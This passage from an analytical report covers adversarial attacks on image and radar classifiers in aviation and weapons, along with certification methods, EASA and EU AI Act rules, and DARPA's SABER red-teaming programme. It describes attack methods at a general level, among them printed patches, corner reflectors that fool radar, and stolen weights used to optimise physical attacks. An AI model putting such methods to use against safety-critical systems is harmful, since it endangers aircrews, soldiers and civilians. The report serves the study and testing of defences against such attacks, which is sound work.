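Passing all of these tests would still cover only a small part of a landing. Each certificate covers 10 centimetres of forward movement, which an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second travels in about 1.4 milliseconds. A kilometre of the approach would therefore require 10,000 certificates for forward movement alone. The method also assumes flat ground with nothing blocking the view, and it does not cover rain, lens flare or an object placed beside the runway to mislead the camera.

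An automatic landing also requires the aircraft's position, which software can calculate from the location of known points such as the runway's corners. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, cites earlier work by Kouvaros and others that verified networks that find such points. These networks can also be required to predict points that fit together geometrically, which avoids having to define a runway in pixels. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes existing checks of this kind. They could catch an attack that displaces one corner, but not one that shifts all the corners consistently.

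### Fast certificates for street scenes

Certificates for much larger images can be very fast if the developer designs the network for them. In Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, the task is to assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of a street scene. The network's design limits how far its scores can move for a given change to the image. If L is this limit and s₁ and s₂ are a pixel's two highest scores, the pixel keeps its class for every change with an L2 size below

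R = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L).

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, R is about 0.49. To change several pixels' classes at once, an attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of the squares of those pixels' radii. If every pixel had these scores, a budget of 5 could change the class of at most 102 of the roughly one million pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image. Spread evenly across the image, that budget would change each colour value by less than one brightness step.

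The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing. Smoothing gives probabilistic certificates, and one smoothing method took 1,204 seconds per image on the same task. Formal verification is far less advanced on this task. According to Massena and colleagues, even the main verification competitions include only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

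Fast certification doesn't solve the runway problem, because the fast certificates cover only small L2 changes to the image, and a slight camera movement can cause a large L2 change. Certifying a system against the changes that happen on every approach is currently slow and often fails, while the changes that can be certified quickly matter little in flight.

### EASA's proposals and an unfinished standard

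Aviation authorities traditionally expect developers to trace software back to written requirements, which is difficult when a network learns its behaviour from data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* notes that developers often rely instead on testing with images not used in training. Yet DO-178C, the standard for software on commercial aircraft, states that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

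The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules to fill this gap. EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. At Level 0, the AI processes information with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems cooperate with them and may act under their supervision, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. The runway classifier would be Level 1 because the pilot makes the decision.

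EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A draft guidance paper from June 2026 extends the discussion to Level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error. These documents show what EASA is likely to expect, but they are not yet binding requirements for aircraft.

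EASA's framework first requires the developer to state where and how the system will work, then to translate this into operating conditions for the network. For a runway detector, these might include distance, approach angle, lighting, weather and runway markings. The training and test data must represent those conditions, and the developer must document how they selected and labelled the data.

Learning assurance is evidence that training has produced a network that is robust and also works on new data. If a detector makes no errors on 3,000 independent test images, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate under the same conditions is below 0.1%. But consecutive images from one approach are nearly identical, so they are not independent. Durand's team therefore assigned whole approaches to either training or testing.

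Formal verification could supply part of the evidence on robustness, but EASA does not require it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's guidance sets objectives without specifying the tools to meet them. EASA managed MLEAP, a research project to find concrete methods for assessing data, performance on new inputs and robustness.

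*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, want evidence of stable behaviour across the whole range of operating conditions, including unusual ones. Certificates around individual test images leave gaps between them, so the developer still needs extensive testing, limits on use and monitoring in service.

The industry standard that might provide more detail, ARP6983/ED-324, is late. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to publish supporting information and worked examples in mid-2027. Developers will find guidance on attacks in a separate report on the information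 security of AI systems, which is also still a draft.

### Failure rates and deliberate interference

In aviation safety assessment, the more severe a failure is, the less often it may happen. For a large airliner, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. Designers often reach such figures by combining independent systems. If a camera and a radio landing aid each give dangerously wrong guidance once in 100,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

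An attacker can break the independence of the two systems by interfering with both during the same approach. Multiplying their failure rates then gives a meaningless estimate of the risk, because the risk depends on whether someone is willing and able to attack. Past failure records contain little information about this.

The same problem affects the error rate of a single network. Suppose a runway detector fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary views. A safety assessment weights this failure by its rarity, but an attacker who can recreate the failing view can cause the failure at will. Formal verification is useful because it covers the worst case within the bounds it checks, however unlikely that case is in normal flight.

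Aviation rules treat deliberate interference separately from random failure. EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could affect safety. Another EU rule, Part-IS, requires aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. EASA lists it among the regulations involved in its work on AI. Both rules require the designer or operator to consider how an attacker might gain access and whether the protections would stop them.

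This approach suits attacks in which an intruder edits the video on its way to a network. It may not cover a printed sheet beside a runway, which changes the light reaching the camera without unauthorised access to any electronics. Airport fences and patrols offer some protection, but a designer could overlook such an object if the safety team considers only natural conditions and the security team considers only computer access. EASA's questions for applicants mention cyber threats and misuse, and the separate security report could state that objects placed in the scene count as attacks.

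The consequences of an attack would depend on the kind of error and how well the pilot can see. If an attack made the runway classifier miss a runway, the unnecessary go-around would waste time and fuel, and repeated go-arounds could disrupt an airport. A false report of a runway would be more dangerous, especially in fog, when the pilot is less likely to notice the mistake. Durand and colleagues describe their application as low-criticality, but the same network would need much stronger evidence if it controlled a Level 3 landing without a pilot to check it.

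### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about adversarial attacks than most safety rules. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must cope with errors and faults and resist attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article names adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks developers must address where appropriate. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy and does not require formal proof, so the developer still has to choose and defend a threat model.

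Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or border control. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

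Article 15 does not become directly binding on the manufacturer of a runway detector on either date. In aviation, the Act instead requires the EU's rule-makers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write detailed rules for AI safety components. According to an information note from the Council of the European Union (2026), the 2026 amendments add this requirement to seven more articles of the main aviation safety law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures.

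EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements. How strictly a developer must test against adversarial examples will therefore depend on the final aviation rules. Rule-makers could satisfy the phrase "taking into account" with a general robustness objective or a specific adversarial test. The Act takes the same indirect approach to cars and to the approval of airport security equipment, including baggage scanners.

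The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15 therefore does not cover a radar classifier sold only to armed forces, even if its maker also builds regulated civilian products. If the maker sold the same classifier for a civilian purpose, the exemption would not cover that use. Any requirement to test purely military systems against adversarial attacks has to come from elsewhere, such as national defence policy or the armed forces' own test rules.

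## DARPA's SABER programme and military testing

Pentagon directives and manuals set the rules on adversarial testing for US forces. DARPA argues that the military still has no established way to run such tests on AI, and in March 2025 it launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a two-year programme to develop one. The programme pays a team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could field within one to three years.

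### From building defences to staging attacks

An earlier DARPA programme, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), developed defences. DARPA (2019) justified it with the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences stopped only particular attacks, so GARD's researchers looked for defences that would work against whole categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, they also produced public tools, including Armory, a virtual platform for testing defences, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying physical patches.

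By March 2024, GARD was ending. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA says the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025.

DARPA's *SABER* states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", which leaves the risk to battlefield systems largely unknown. The SABER programme addresses this gap, which better defences could not fill. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a defence needs to know how often the attack would work in the field.

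DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), explains why laboratory results may mislead. Researchers often give the attacker the model's weights and direct control of its input. They also tend to test on single images, whereas on a battlefield the sensor and target both move, and the light and weather change. DARPA therefore treats published results as an upper bound on what an attack could achieve.

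The public record largely supports DARPA's premise for military systems. RAND's printed patches did not hide a Jeep from a drone, for example. Civilian systems are a partial exception, because two sticker designs hid stop signs from a production car in every run. An enemy might also exceed the published rates by combining several methods where a researcher tests one.

### Four kinds of attack in combination

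SABER's attackers may combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which uses emissions such as radio waves to disrupt sensors. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages the programme, marks eight points where an enemy could attack a typical system, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data, the model and the feed that supplies it with new images. Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has focused too much on the model.

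Combining a physical attack with a cyber intrusion can give its designers knowledge of the target model that they usually lack. If an intruder copies the model's weights, the designers can optimise the patch or reflector layout on the real model instead of a substitute. This could make the attack much more effective, since the simulated radar attack SMGAA worked far less often on networks other than the one it was optimised on.

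DARPA allows only attacks that work through the AI. Attackers may use a cyberattack to change the steering by altering the model's weights, but they may not take control of the steering directly. This keeps the exercises focused on weaknesses that ordinary cybersecurity tests may miss. It also excludes many cheaper options, so SABER cannot test RAND's argument that an enemy would choose one of them instead.

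### Teams, exercises and timetable

Contractors develop the attack methods, and one contractor combines them in a toolkit. Other teams supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect. Because this team assesses its own attacks, an independent assessor would make the results easier to trust.

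In the first exercise, the attackers try to reduce the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle driving to a set destination. The vehicle will probably carry cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. In the second, they try to make drones fail reconnaissance or strike missions. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses existing methods to provide a baseline.

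The attackers receive no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". The latter presumably means that the attacker cannot query the model. Testing the same system at each level would show how well secrecy protects it, which RAND could study only on small photographs.

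Each experiment lasts at least seven days, which may limit how many missions the team can run. Even if a drone completed 20 out of 20 independent missions under attack, its true failure rate could be as high as 14% (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95% confidence). DARPA also excludes work on defences from SABER. The system's developers will receive feedback on its weaknesses but no funding from the programme to fix them.

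DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems, and HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* lists an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. BAE's contract runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov (2026). The table applies DARPA's 24-month plan to those dates.

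| Stage | Months | Dates, if counted from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | February to May 2026 |
| Ground vehicle exercise | 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| Drone exercise | 14–22 | March to November 2027 |
| Final review | 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 |

On this timetable, three of the four ground vehicle experiments would have taken place by the end of November 2026. No results appear to be public, and many may never be, because participants in the exercises need a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

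### How DARPA scores the attackers

SABER's main measure is the effectiveness of the attacking team:

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights θ sum to one and set the importance of each factor. DARPA wants R to rise above its baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

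Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so P = 0.5, and T and C are both 0.4. If performance has a weight of 0.5 and the other two have 0.25 each, R is 1/0.45, or 2.22. If the team then halves both the time and the cost, R rises by 29% to 1/0.35, or 2.86. That is enough to meet the target for the third experiment, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. A cheaper and faster attack is a greater threat, but readers cannot tell from R alone which of the three factors improved.

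Bastian's slides also contain two apparent mistakes. For the drones, they define P, the performance measure under attack, as the mission failure rate. A more damaging attack would then raise P and lower R, so the formula works only with the success rate. The slides also describe 1/R as a stand-in for security risk, but 1/R falls as attacks improve. DARPA may have corrected both points since March 2025. If it publishes results, speeds and mission success rates would be more useful than R.

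### From fooling rate to mission risk

Mission risk depends on the fooling rate, but also on how often the system looks, what else might detect the target, how often an enemy tries the attack and how much harm each error causes.

In the SAIPAS simulation, four corner reflectors fooled a radar classifier 69% of the time. If a radar looks at a vehicle five times and needs only one correct result to find it, the chance of missing the vehicle depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, all five looks fail with probability 0.69⁵, or about 16%. If the reflectors defeat either every look or none, the chance stays at 69%.

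The truth probably lies between these extremes. Because the reflectors stay in place, two looks from nearly the same direction are likely to give the same result, but a look from the other side may give a different one. If the looks share one outcome half of the time and are independent otherwise, all five fail about 42% of the time.

A second sensor and human checks reduce the risk further. In the table, the camera misses the vehicle 30% of the time, whether or not the radar detects it, and analysts' spot checks find one in ten of the vehicles that both sensors miss. All the numbers except the 69% are invented for illustration.

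| Means of finding the vehicle | Vehicle missed, if looks are independent | Vehicle missed, if all looks share one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One radar look | 69% | 69% |
| Five radar looks | 16% | 69% |
| Five looks and a camera | 4.7% | 21% |
| Five looks, a camera and spot checks | 4.2% | 19% |

The same fooling rate can therefore lead to a risk of 4% or 69%. The camera's contribution also depends on the attacker. If the crew hides the vehicle from the camera with a net that does not affect the radar, the 19% in the last row rises to 62%.

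These figures count every misclassification as a miss, which may overstate the risk. SAIPAS succeeds if a T-72 tank receives any wrong label. An analyst searching for tanks would still find the T-72 if it were labelled "T-62", but not if it were labelled "bulldozer".

Extra looks also produce more false alarms. Suppose the radar searches ten sites with a disguised vehicle and 1,000 empty ones, and each look at an empty site has a 2% chance of a false alarm. One look per site finds about three vehicles and raises 20 false alarms, while five independent looks find about eight vehicles and raise 96. If the reflectors defeat either all five looks or none, the radar still finds only about three vehicles, but false alarms may rise just as much. An analyst using a surveillance system might check the 76 extra false alarms in a few hours, but a weapon that selects its own targets could make a mistaken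 attack after each one.

The effect of the attack also depends on how often the enemy uses it. If the enemy uses it for one vehicle in ten, the 19% in the table means that the attack causes 1.9% of all vehicles to be missed. RAND's finding that an enemy has easier ways to hide suggests that the attack would be used rarely. SABER can estimate how an attack would affect a mission, which is far more informative than a fooling rate, but it can't estimate how often an enemy would attempt one.

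### What US rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires these weapons to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The armed services must design any AI in the weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. Tests must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system with new data, which would help them respond to new paint or a new reflector layout.

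An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised ones that defend bases and vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

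The directive sets no maximum fooling rate or minimum number of attacks to test. Developers must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the rigour of the test depends on those requirements. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would apply to a drone on a strike mission but not to an unarmed supply vehicle, even if the same attack worked on both.

More detailed guidance is recent. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual from that December, covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For testing during development, the department issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a separate guidebook on autonomous systems that September. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information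 centre, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how. In March 2025, DARPA still considered the military's procedures for testing AI security far less developed than those for cybersecurity.

Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the reported answers were not specifically about adversarial attacks, but such attacks are harder to detect on a system that no one monitors.

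### Fewer testers and faster fielding

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of major US weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), he said that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. The office had 94 staff, including 82 civilians, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025). The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

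A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked expertise on some programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster development routes. Directive 3000.09 requires testing of the weapons it covers even when DOT&E does not oversee them, but the service that wants the weapon may then have no independent office checking its tests.

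The cuts also affect SABER, because DARPA named DOT&E as one of the organisations that would take over its methods. Running realistic attacks requires specialists in several fields, and an office with too few staff for its existing work may struggle to use a new toolkit.

The government wants to field autonomous systems faster. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December. On 30 September, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is meant to create an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

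The officials behind this policy argue that slow procurement is itself dangerous. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth says war is changing faster than the process that supports it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the project's leaders promise to judge systems by competitions, exercises and combat performance rather than paperwork.

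The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. Russia's striped trucks appeared about four months after Azov's modified drones entered combat, and one SABER exercise takes more than twice that long. A test that takes longer than four months may measure resistance to a countermeasure the enemy has already replaced, and while it runs, soldiers go without a system that might have protected them.

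GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy could deliberately cause a hastily fielded weapon to hit friendly troops or civilians to make a host country restrict US access to its bases. The letter cites no case of this, but a single success would be enough to achieve the attacker's aim.

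The disagreement is largely about whether users will discover errors after fielding and how much harm the errors will do first. A reconnaissance drone's crash exposes the fault and does little harm, so rapid fielding may be the best way to improve the drone. But when a detector misses a disguised truck, the error goes unrecorded, and combat records will make the detector look better than it is. An enemy can also save an attack for an important battle, when it could affect every system running the same software. These are strong reasons to test weapons that choose their own targets against adversarial attacks before fielding them, even if other tests can wait.

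Independent testing can be quick. A seven-day attack exercise need not delay a weapon much if trained staff and a suitable range are already available, but the staff cuts make that less likely. A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems that could run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That could shorten the wait for a test, but the command that wants the weapons would also judge whether they work.
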